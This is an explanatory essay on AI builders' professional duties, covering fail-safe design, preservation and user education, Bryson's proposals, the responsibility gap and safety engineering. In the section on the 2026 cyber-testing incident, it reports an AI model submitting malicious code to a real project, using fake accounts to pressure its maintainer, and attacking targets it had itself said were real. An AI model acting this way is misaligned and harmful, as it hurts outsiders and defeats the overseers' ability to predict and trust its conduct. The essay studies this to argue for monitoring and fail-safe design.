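# Professional obligations of AI builders: fail-safe design, preservation of valuable systems and education of users

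## What are AI builders said to owe, and where does the claim come from?

Engineers, doctors and others whose work strangers depend on have professional obligations, which are duties that come with an expert role, beyond the duties everyone has. An engineer who designs a bridge, for example, must calculate its loads properly, and owes this to everyone who will cross it, including people who never paid for it. Since the late 1990s the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, at first with Philip Kime, has argued that people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have professional obligations too, and that most of these are not new. On this view, builders should make sure that systems society relies on fail safely, protect systems that have cultural value, and help users understand what they are using.

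In this argument, an artefact is anything people make for a purpose, such as a bridge, a book or a computer program. An AI builder is a person or organisation that designs, trains or assembles an AI system. The operator runs the system, and the user interacts with it. For a program that scores loan applications, the builder may be a software firm, the operator a bank, and the user a clerk or customer. One company can be both builder and operator.

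A fail-safe system is one that ends up in a safe state when it fails, though people often use the term to mean "very reliable". Railway brakes show the difference. In the early direct-air brake, a compressor sent air down a pipe to every car to apply the brakes, so a burst pipe meant no brakes. In George Westinghouse's automatic brake of around 1870, each car carries its own reservoir of compressed air, and pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. If air escapes or the cars separate, the pressure drops and a valve on each car lets the reservoir apply the brakes. The entire train then comes to a halt, according to ASME's *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*. The pipe is no less likely to burst than before, but a burst now leaves the train stopped, which is the safe state.

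An engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a fail-safe system as one that "will attain a safe state and remain safe" when it loses the energy that activates it. This definition suits brakes and valves better than AI, since a program can have all the power it needs and still give a wrong answer. Here, a system is fail-safe if any kind of failure leaves it in a state that does no harm. Some systems have no such state. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air the way a train can stop on the line, so aircraft designers install duplicates of critical parts.

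### The argument of 1998

The claim about AI builders' obligations began as a reply to other computer scientists. *Just Another Artifact*, a 1998 conference paper by Bryson and Kime, describes a workshop held at Tufts University three years earlier. The participants were discussing a future in which machines would make all critical decisions and inevitably conclude that humanity was not worth supporting. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that this might not happen, other participants called him "conservative".

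Bryson and Kime thought that such fears, and the matching hopes of living on through machines, came from over-identification, their term for treating a machine as more like oneself than it is. They wrote that the real dangers of AI were "no different from those of other artifacts": the people in control of a system might misuse it, out of carelessness or malice. They therefore proposed ordinary precautions, starting with human audits, at regular intervals, of nondeterministic programs (those that can behave differently on the same input). They also suggested that other programs of substantially different architecture could "possibly" run alongside as monitors. Programs built the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so a near-copy would be a poor monitor. They noted that crewed space flight already took such precautions with conventional software.

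Their model of good practice was the detection of card fraud. Card companies were using machine learning to profile customers' spending and spot purchases that did not fit. No one was jailed on the program's output alone. When it flagged a purchase, a human account officer telephoned the customer to ask about it.

Bryson and Kime revised the paper for a large AI conference in 2011, under the title *Just an Artifact*. They kept the auditing and dropped the differently built monitors, although for the space-flight comparison they now cited a 1976 article on managing the space shuttle's redundant computers. In their updated fraud example, a card company might disable a card automatically, and the customer could phone to discuss it. This is a significant change, because the program could now act before a person was involved, whereas in the 1998 version a person stood between the program and the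 customer.

Both versions contain elements of the three duties, but neither lists them. Bryson and Kime concluded in 1998 that AI in charge of defence or utilities deserves the care people should already take with their computers and piping, and that AI which carries human culture deserves the respect people owe to libraries and works of art. Their last piece of advice, which they did not yet call an obligation, was to worry less about anthropomorphism and more about making AI "visible and understood where it already exists".

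### The Humanoid Agent-builders League

In *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, Bryson (2000) says that the builders and managers of an artefact "trusted with servicing society", such as a sewage plant or an intelligent credit checker, must ensure that it works properly and guarantee that fail-safe mechanisms are in place. Bryson also says that artefacts with cultural value deserve protection, which engineers can provide for AI as publishers have for Shakespeare, by making the work easy to replicate and keeping a backup off site. Finally, Bryson holds that engineers must educate people to make them as likely as possible to understand "the purpose and experiences" of the devices they receive.

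These obligations cover different ranges of systems. The fail-safe duty applies only to systems that society relies on, and managers share it with builders, so an operator cannot leave it all to the supplier. The duty to protect depends on a system's cultural value, which Bryson gave no test for. The duty to educate has no such condition, so it would cover toys as well as power stations.

Bryson's reasons for placing these obligations on builders came partly from working on Cog, a humanoid robot project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 1993 and 1994. Strangers who heard about the project, many of them doctoral students at Harvard and MIT, kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug the robot. At the time, Cog was a collection of aluminium and motors that did not work and had no plug. She granted that anecdotes are not data, but thought the confusion was common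 enough for a manufacturer to exploit. This matters because people have limited time and devotion, and what they give to a machine that needs neither is lost to some person or animal. Her other reason was that builders can lose control of what they make once it is finished. By her account, it was only after watching the first bomb explode that the physicists of the Manhattan Project petitioned the American government not to drop the remaining ones on cities, and by then somebody else owned the bombs. On this view, people who want a say in how a thing is used should exercise it while they are building it.

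Her remedy was a professional body whose members would make three promises to consumers:

- Honesty, or the right to knowledge. Nobody should persuade consumers that an artificial agent's requirements matter as much as those of people or animals, or press them to spend time or money for the agent's benefit. Products would carry a disclaimer explaining that the agent's apparent joy or suffering is a programmer's device. In products for the emotionally immature, the characters themselves would deliver a simpler version.
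- Serenity, or the right to autosave. Any agent that learns would come with a means of saving its "personal" state, so that a crash or a power cut does not wipe out a character to which someone has grown attached. Users could still choose to let their characters die, as players of role-playing games often do.
- Selflessness, or the right to be biocentric. Nobody should build an artificial life form that will suffer, have political ambitions or have good reason to fear its own death. If an agent becomes an object of human culture, its makers must keep a way of recreating it after a catastrophe, so that saving the agent never competes with saving a human or animal life.

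The code covers the three duties unevenly. Its honesty rule reduces the duty to educate users to product labelling. Backup appears twice, once to comfort attached users and once to spare people a terrible choice. Fail-safe mechanisms are missing. This is understandable in a league for makers of humanoid characters, who do not usually run infrastructure such as sewage plants, but it means that the first code Bryson built around the duties omits the most familiar engineering duty of the three.

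Bryson modelled the league on magicians' societies. She argued that these societies teach members their ethical responsibilities and have the standing to teach the public how thoroughly a professional can deceive it, which helps somewhat to check faith healers and other charlatans. The model fits awkwardly, because the code she reprinted, which the International Brotherhood of Magicians and the Society of American Magicians approved in 1993, opens by committing members to oppose the wilful exposure of magic's methods to the public. None of its six articles requires a magician to educate an audience. Bryson recognised at least some of this difficulty, noting that AI is a science as well as a trade, so its practitioners should arguably have fewer secrets to keep.

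The proposal was partly playful. It was a six-page paper for a workshop in Birmingham, and its acronym, HAL, is the name of the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Members could buy T-shirts reading "Robots Won't Rule" and "You Have a Right to Autosave". One reviewer thought the idea was a joke, and Bryson conceded that it was hard to be fully serious about something "so obviously fun", but she insisted that the ethical concerns were real. She planned minimal dues, a web page and an optional mailing list, but no procedure for disciplining anyone. She hoped that if enough developers followed the code, the public would learn what to expect of artificial characters and would help police the other developers. The three duties therefore entered the literature as one engineer's opinion, stated in a couple of paragraphs and supported by analogy, without the backing of a profession.

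### The Principles of Robotics

Something closer to official backing came ten years later, in September 2010, when two British public funders invited roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and people from industry and the arts to a retreat on robotics. The funders were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. According to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), they worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the academics present wanted a document to show for their time, though the funders had not asked for one.

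Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, scribbled the first three rules on the back of an envelope. Blogging that week as Pangloss (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, she explained the thought behind them, for which she thanked the roboticist Alan Winfield. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics instruct robots, but robots cannot understand or reason about laws. The people who design, buy and operate them can. A small group that included Winfield and Bryson then added two more rules, on transparency and on attribution. The EPSRC put the text online in 2011, and a journal printed it in 2017 with only minor corrections. The five rules, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, present them, come to this:

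1. Nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, unless national security calls for it.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of emotion or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
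5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues kept the duty to make systems safe, but in a general form. They wanted standards and tests like those for household appliances and children's toys to be in place before any robot reaches the market. They mentioned off-switches once, as an example of how designers might respect the law and a person's privacy. They did not require that a robot end in a safe state when it fails. A manufacturer could arguably satisfy the third rule by testing thoroughly, without considering what happens if a tested robot still fails.

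The drafters turned the duty to educate users into a duty of transparency. They worried that once a user grows attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could invent needs for the toy and charge the family for them. Nearly the same worry lies behind HAL's honesty promise. The drafters therefore wanted anyone who owns or meets a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is, perhaps from a bar-code or a public register. This is a weaker demand than Bryson's of 2000, because a builder can meet it by publishing a register entry even if nobody reads it. The seven general messages that accompany the rules are the closest the text comes to a commitment to teach, and one of them commits roboticists to contacting journalists who print erroneous accounts.

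Preservation disappeared from the Principles, in which no rule or message mentions backup or cultural value. Edwards's draft had allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", but the group struck out a phrase permitting "self-defence" because its members did not think a robot should ever be armed to protect itself. They left only a remark that owners may want to protect their robots, as they protect houses and cars. The most likely reason for the omission is that the Principles treat robots as products, which a shop can replace. Bryson acknowledged in 2016 that a robot could also be a unique work of art, unlike a commoditised product. A summary of her own views, added the day before a workshop on the Principles, still lists "backed-up minds, mass-produced bodies" among the things builders owe.

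Unlike the earlier list, the fifth rule provided a way to find the person who owes the duty. Bryson compared it to a car's number plate. If a car crashes through the wall of a house, the householder can trace its owner even if the car is empty, and the same should be true of a robot.

The drafters did not intend any of the five Principles as hard-and-fast law, although a British Standard on robot ethics incorporated them in 2016. That April the workshop met in Sheffield to review the text. In *Ethical Principles of Robotics*, Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report that it unanimously concluded the Principles should be amended through "a thorough and inclusive process". They also describe a heated debate over whether a robot could ever be more than a machine or a tool. Bryson and Kime's whole case had depended on the claim that it could not.

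## Is AI enough like other artefacts for the same duties to apply?

Bryson and Kime argue that AI is one more artefact. In the 2011 version of their paper, before turning to machines, they discuss what ethics does for a society, which is largely to hold it together. Punishment alone could not do this, they point out, because a good percentage of the population would have to join the police. Most decent behaviour therefore comes from people's own sense of obligation, which Bryson and Kime think depends on identification. People care about whatever they would feel bad for if someone hurt it. The feeling is strongest for their own past and future selves and their families, followed by neighbours and others with whom they have something in common.

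People identify with machines because of how they came to define themselves. For most of history the things most like humans were other animals, so people defined humans by what animals seemed to lack, chiefly language, mathematics and reason. A machine that talks or calculates has those features, although it has little else in common with a human life. People over-identify with it and assume it has other human traits too. Because humans want power, for instance, they expect any intelligent system to want it. Bryson and Kime's counterexample is Deep Blue, a chess computer that could beat most people although nothing in its program represented power or human society, except perhaps the values of the pieces. Over-identification leads people to misjudge what a machine can do and to give it too much weight against their other obligations.

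The last part of the argument is that people control AI systems, since they design, commission and operate them. Computers can magnify a mistake, but so can levers, pulleys and organised government. The danger in each case is misuse by the people in charge. Societies already have duties to deal with such misuse, so Bryson and Kime conclude that AI calls for the same care as other technology.

The psychological part of this argument supports the conclusion less than it seems to. It explains why somemight fear or love a machine for bad reasons, but people can over-identify with a machine that is also dangerous in some new way. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim about control, which one of Bryson and Kime's own examples somewhat weakens. They note that Internet worms have disabled computers around the world by monopolising their processors, and that this can happen without the programmer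 or the program intending it. They use the case to show that a program can compete for resources without having ambitions, but it also shows that a program can do harm its maker did not choose.

Their conclusion also combines the claim that ordinary professional duties apply to AI with the claim that those duties suffice. If they do, a builder who takes as much care as a good designer of bridges or power stations has done everything required. The first claim is easy to accept, since people make AI and strangers depend on it. The second also requires that AI create no new kind of duty and that the familiar ways of meeting the old duties still work on it.

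### The duty to keep AI an artefact

Writing alone in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) added a duty that other engineers do not have. The title is deliberately provocative, but she explains that by "slaves" she means servants whom people own, not people whom others own. Her central demand is that builders make robots to which their owners owe nothing. As in the HAL code, backups should spare people any choice between saving a robot and saving a person. Robots should not look human if builders can avoid it, and owners should be able to get at the program underneath the friendly interface. A robot also need not suffer when it fails at something, because its builders decide whether it treats frustration as distress or as a sign that its plan needs changing.

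*Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) gave this demand a more general basis. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe duties for its own sake. Bryson accepts that a society could treat AI as a moral patient, since societies already treat certain books and flags somewhat like this, and that engineers might one day build AI that meets current requirements for the status. But she asks who would benefit, and thinks the main effect would be to let sellers and operators escape responsibility. Citizens might, for example, blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when they should blame a politician. She therefore concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would owe duties.

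Bryson and Kime treated AI's status as just an artefact as a fact in 1998 and 2011, but in her own papers of 2010 and 2016, Bryson argues that builders have to make sure it stays one. Bridge designers don't need to worry that a bridge will turn into something with claims of its own. If Bryson is right, AI builders have at least one professional obligation beyond the ordinary ones, so her own work counts against the claim that ordinary duties suffice.

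### Behaviour that nobody chose

Bryson and Kime assume that the people who design and run a system control what it does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this stops being true when machines learn. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. A machine's operating manual helps to determine who is responsible, because it describes how the machine will behave and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Matthias gives the example of a candle, for which the manual is common knowledge. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

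A machine that keeps learning while it works has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had told it to ignore the 34th floor. Better engineering would not completely remove the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. An inspector could not have read the lift's plans in advance either, because a neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, not as a list of facts or rules. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the things such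 machines do, and that society, which will not give the machines up, must find a way to deal with this "responsibility gap". *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* attributes a similar view to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, and gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone.

The best reply is that builders can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance of it. One of Matthias's own examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They knew that some healthy patients would get a frightening result, though not which ones, and they preferred this to missing cancers. Matthias objects, correctly, that statistical knowledge is no guarantee against errors, but professional duties seldom demand a guarantee. Westinghouse could design a fail-safe brake without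 knowing which pipe would burst. Similarly, the lift's manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that no passenger waits longer than five minutes, whatever the learned schedule recommends.

Bryson argues that if someone's dog or car kills a child, the owner is not guilty of murder but may well be guilty of negligence or manslaughter. She sees no reason to treat a robot differently, even if it uses neural networks. Even if nobody can say what each component of a network means, she argues, people understand the principles of machine learning well enough for "moral clarity", and designers remain responsible for watching for unexpected effects.

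Matthias is also mainly concerned with whom to blame after an accident, whereas professional obligations concern what builders should do beforehand. It could be unfair to blame anyone for a particular accident even though the builders should have tested more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps along these lines. One occurs when the people who design or use AI are unaware of their obligations, or are unable or unmotivated to act on them. This gap is a reason to state the obligations more clearly rather than drop them.

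The reply works best when the possible failures are few. A lift can be late, stop in the wrong place or trap someone, and its maker can plan for each of these. Listing what a general-purpose AI agent might do is much harder. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several such agents could attack computer networks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off their developers' safeguards against cyberattacks so that it could see the most they could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted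 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Most of the causes that AISI lists in its *Incident Report* are familiar, although the incident looks at first like a clear case of Matthias's gap. The report states that nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone, and that AISI had not expected it to direct its internet access at real people. Anthropic had built the model but was not running the test. By its own account, however, AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed telling. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate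 means. Nobody had set up monitoring specific to the test, so the first warning came from a general security system that detected unusual data leaving the network. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and similar incidents at AI companies, "You just don't test without monitoring" (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). A careful operator could have met the duty to monitor without predicting this particular attack, and Bryson and Kime had recommended regular audits and monitors in 1998.

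Later findings are harder to reconcile with treating AI like other artefacts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulated copies of the original. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A builder who had relied on the model's answers to predict its conduct would therefore have been badly misled. The cause is also difficult to find. In a separate account of security incidents, Anthropic reported that it had searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, though such reasoning had become less common across its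 released models over time.

AISI saw only a few of these events, under conditions ordinary users do not have, so they do not show how often models behave this way elsewhere. They still help separate the two claims. AISI and Anthropic both had ordinary duties to test the system, watch it and correct its faults, and nothing in the incident suggests that these duties stop applying when a machine learns. But engineers usually meet such duties by testing a component until they can trust the results and tracing a failure to its cause. Neither method worked as well here as it does on a brake valve, which is a good reason to doubt that the ordinary standard of care is enough.

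### More than tools

The Principles of Robotics, which Boden and colleagues drafted, describe robots in one place as multi-use tools and in another as just tools. Tony Prescott, a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, accepts the first description but rejects the second in *Robots are not just tools* (2017). He thinks Boden and colleagues moved from the first to the second by assuming that what is true of most current robots must be true of any robot. A robot that keeps an elderly person company may be both a tool and a companion, and Prescott thinks the interesting ethical problems arise because it is both. He has a commercial interest in the subject, as a director of a company that develops companion robots, but his argument does not depend on it.

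Prescott distinguishes what robots are from how people see them, which gives four possibilities. He argues that the Principles deal with only one of them.

| | People see robots as tools | People see robots as more than tools |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are only tools | Makers must answer for their robots and avoid deceptive design | People may form attachments to robots, or believe that they suffer, however obvious the machinery is |
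| Robots have some psychological capacities | People may mistreat something that can suffer, without realising it | People will have to live alongside a new kind of being |

There is good evidence that people can respond to artefacts as if they were alive. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a crude animation of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons, although no one had disguised them as anything else. Some Japanese owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, have mourned when their robots broke down for good. Prescott doubts that such people are always deceived. They may be like cinema audiences, who can be moved by characters they know are invented. If so, it may be naive to expect that showing people a robot's machinery will decide how they treat it.

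Bryson and Prescott are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Bryson also compares robots with fictional characters and plush toys, and wants people to be able to enjoy the emotional engagement while knowing that the robot is not a moral patient. She wants most healthy adults to be able to make informed decisions about how much money and feeling to invest. In 2010 she remarked that some people talk to their plants, and that this does little harm because their neighbours and relatives know that plants do not understand. Prescott's evidence suggests that such knowledge may influence behaviour less than Bryson hopes. Builders would then find it harder to meet their duty to educate users, but they would still have that duty.

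The bottom row of the table is a more serious challenge, but Prescott's argument adds duties without removing any. Guide dogs are both working animals and companions that can suffer, so their trainers owe blind people a dog that is safe in traffic and also owe the dog decent treatment. If a robot turned out to be more than a tool, its builder would still have to make it fail safely, but it would be an open question what else the builder owed and to whom.

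### Machines that might be moral patients

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that builders could owe something to the AI itself. If one being deserves moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them. They think there could be an AI that differs from a human being in no relevant way, and that such an AI would deserve similar consideration. Having been made by someone would not weaken its claim. Its makers would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. Their argument is about possible AI, so it does not show that any existing system deserves moral consideration.

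Schwitzgebel and Garza propose two rules for designers: AI should provoke reactions in users that fit its real moral status, and designers should avoid making AI whose status is unclear. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo, 2025) develops the first rule. A design can go wrong by making users care too much or too little about a system, or by provoking the wrong kind of feeling. Bryson's worry about talking toys is that users will care too much about them. She pays less attention to users caring too little, because she does not expect builders to make anything that deserves more care than users give it.

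Bryson's best answer to the whole problem is that people can remain agnostic about whether AI has experiences, because they can refrain from building motivation systems that involve suffering. She adds that many AI systems already act on their own initiative "and none of them suffer". Her advice is sensible if builders know which designs would lead to suffering, but Prescott cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that people might unknowingly build robots that suffer. Bryson also assumes that builders choose a system's motives. This was a fair description of the hand-written programs of the 1990s, but Anthropic's difficulty in explaining Mythos 5's reasoning suggests that it doesn't describe large trained models well. The objection about learned behaviour therefore also makes the objection about suffering harder to answer.

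By contrast, the philosopher Stephen Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends building artificial persons designed to want to do work people dislike. His example is a robot that enjoys clean laundry as much as a retriever enjoys fetching. He argues that it would not be a slave, because nobody would be forcing it to act against its will. His defence excludes altering the desires of a person who already exists. Many people reply that it would be monstrous to engineer human beings who love laundry. Petersen shares this intuition but finds it surprisingly hard to justify, and he thinks the explanations that succeed do not apply to robots. For example, an Aristotelian can say that there is a natural way for humans to flourish, but there is no natural way for a robot to be.

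If Petersen is right, Bryson's ban on building moral patients is too strict. But builders would still have duties that makers of ordinary artefacts do not. Petersen grants that his laundry robot would be a person and that stopping it from doing laundry could wrong it, whereas a washing machine cannot be wronged. A builder who followed Petersen would therefore need to consider what happens to the robot when its owner buys a better one.

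Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but it has already acted on the possibility. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (*Business Standard*, 2026) reports that the company announced in October 2026 that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The rule covers extreme cases and leaves room for ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, holds that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to *TechSpot* (2026), he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models will become very hard to control if they are trained to believe that their welfare matters.

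No existing test can settle whether Suleyman is right about consciousness. His prediction about control is separate and could be correct even if models do have experiences. Builders would then have to choose between treating a system well and keeping it under control, which is the kind of conflict Bryson wanted them to avoid creating. The ban on cruelty to chatbots can be defended without settling either question. Bryson concedes that the best argument she knows against her own position is that people who mistreat something humanlike may go on to treat other people or animals worse. That reason alone could make the ban worth having, though the ban might also encourage users to over-identify with chatbots.

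### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), makes the recent argument closest to Bryson and Kime's. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They think the companies that develop and deploy AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, as with other technologies.

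Bryson and Kime consider AI ordinary because people make it for their own purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it ordinary, but rely more on how slowly it spreads. An invention has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work, before it has much effect. This took decades with earlier technologies, and a similar pace would give regulators, insurers and professions time to adapt. Their argument is easier to test than Bryson and Kime's, because AI could turn out to spread too fast for institutions to keep up. It also supports a weaker claim about duties, because if safety depends on institutions adapting, today's standards of care may not be the ones AI needs.

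Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in this direction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's capabilities. But they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They want institutions to reform, and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks. So even the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology no longer suggest that existing arrangements are enough. Their position fits well with the claim that builders of AI have the same duties as builders of other things, but gives little support to the idea that they can meet those duties in the same ways as before.

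## How can a system that learns be made to fail safely?

Fail-safe design has the longest history in engineering of the duties Bryson proposed. It depends on distinguishing reliability from safety. Reliability means that a component seldom departs from its specification, and safety means that the whole system seldom causes harm, whatever its components do. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates this with an example from Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises can make the tank safer even if its walls are thin.

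Machine learning projects often concentrate on preventing errors. According to the same chapter, people in industry, government and universities tend to discuss a model's accuracy, or its robustness to small changes in the input, as though this were the same as safety. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can do as much harm as before. The chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and making the system around it safe anyway.

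### The Therac-25

The best-known case of engineers forgetting this involved ordinary software. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some patients and seriously injuring others (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). It could treat people with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took a much stronger electron beam, and a turntable had to put the right equipment between that beam and the patient. Earlier Therac machines used software mainly for the operator's convenience and relied for safety on hardware interlocks, physical devices that block a dangerous action. Computing Cases' *System Safety* reports that the designers of the Therac-25 removed many of the interlocks and left the checking to software.

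One of the Therac-25's software errors caused harm only if the operator edited a prescription very quickly. Leveson and Turner found that the older Therac-20 contained the same error, but its interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-25 had instruments to measure the dose, but the intense beam overwhelmed them, so they gave low readings when the patient was in most danger.

Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that factory staff and hospitals had run these machines for thousands of hours without an accident. He concluded that designers must keep failures from becoming catastrophic, since they could not hope to find every failure in advance. In February 1987 the FDA declared the machine defective and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. The manufacturer also added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single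 pulse. This circuit works whether the cause is a software bug or a broken part, so it protects patients from bugs that nobody has found.

Leveson and Turner advised engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and never to rely on software alone for safety. The industry has only partly followed this advice. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

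### Four strategies

Engineers have four broad ways to make a system safer: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) worked out what each could mean for a system that learns. They point out that training usually minimises the average error over a set of examples. This deals with risk, where the builder knows the odds of a bad outcome, but not with epistemic uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, perhaps because the examples include nothing like the case at hand. They define safety as reducing both, for outcomes bad enough to count as harm.

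Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when builders fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard is often a pattern that holds only in the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models simple enough for people to read, and inputs that cause the outcome. At IBM, Varshney's team built a model to predict which employees would resign within six months. Because the team had insisted on readable rules, they noticed that some predictions depended on contracts that obliged people from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period, and that would not predict anything once the period ended. An explanation added afterwards to an opaque model would not have given the same assurance, because it is not the rule the model uses.

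Few builders of large models can follow this advice, because nobody can read billions of learned numbers as a list of rules. Builders can still remove hazards from the model's surroundings. For example, without an internet connection, the agents in AISI's July 2026 tests could not have reached real people's software, whatever they had learned.

Safety reserves are the margins that engineers add to a calculated load. A bridge might have to bear three times the heaviest traffic its designers expect. For a learned model, the equivalent is to give up some accuracy under familiar conditions in return for smaller losses under unfamiliar ones. Suppose a hospital trains a model on city patients and may later use it on rural ones. The best possible model for each group would misread 2% of scans in the city and 4% in the countryside. Model A misreads 2% and 12%, and model B misreads 3% and 5%. Model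 A matches the best possible model in the city but makes three times as many errors as necessary in the countryside. Model B makes at most one and a half times as many as necessary in either place, so a cautious builder would choose B.

In general, the builder looks for the model *h* that minimises the largest value of R(*h*, θ) / R₀(θ). Here θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(*h*, θ) for the model's expected loss under those conditions, and R₀(θ) for the lowest loss any model could achieve under them. The method protects only against conditions the builder thought to include.

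Safe fail is another name for fail-safe design. Examples include Westinghouse's brake, electrical fuses and the dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go. Varshney and Alemzadeh's main example in machine learning is a model that declines to answer. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. For learned systems, Varshney and Alemzadeh add open data and interfaces that steer non-specialists away from mistakes in setting up a model. They point out that outside auditors need the data as well as the source code, because the data shape a model's behaviour as much as the code does. The human audits that Bryson and Kime recommended in 1998 are also procedural safeguards.

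Some of these strategies are better than others. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of programmable equipment, ranks the ways of reducing a risk, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. This ranking appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reprints the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. A builder who accepts the ranking cannot treat educating users as a substitute for making a system fail safely.

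### Refusing to answer

A reject option is a rule that makes a model withhold its answer when it is not confident enough and pass the case on, usually to a person. The right threshold depends on how bad mistakes and refusals are. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none and a refusal carries a penalty of *d*. If the model's preferred answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. This is greater than *d* when *p* is below 1 − *d*, so the model should refuse in those cases.

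For example, if one mistake is as bad as twenty referrals, *d* is 0.05, and the model should refuse whenever its confidence is below 95%. For a case with a *p* of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 if the model answers and 0.05 if it refers the case. The rule as stated assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. When one kind is worse, such as the missed cancers in Matthias's example, the builder has to assign each kind its own loss before comparing answers with refusal.

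A harder problem is that the model only estimates *p*, and the estimate is worst where the training data are sparse. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) in effect draws a boundary between the classes, and usually reports low confidence for cases near it. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this makes sense where there are plenty of examples, because the boundary then runs through a region where the classes overlap. In a region with no examples, the position of the boundary depends entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. A case there may be far from the boundary and get a confidence of 99%, although the training data contained nothing like it. The rule would then let the model answer where its builder has least reason to trust it.

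The IBM team found such a case in an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person, regardless of how confident the model appears.

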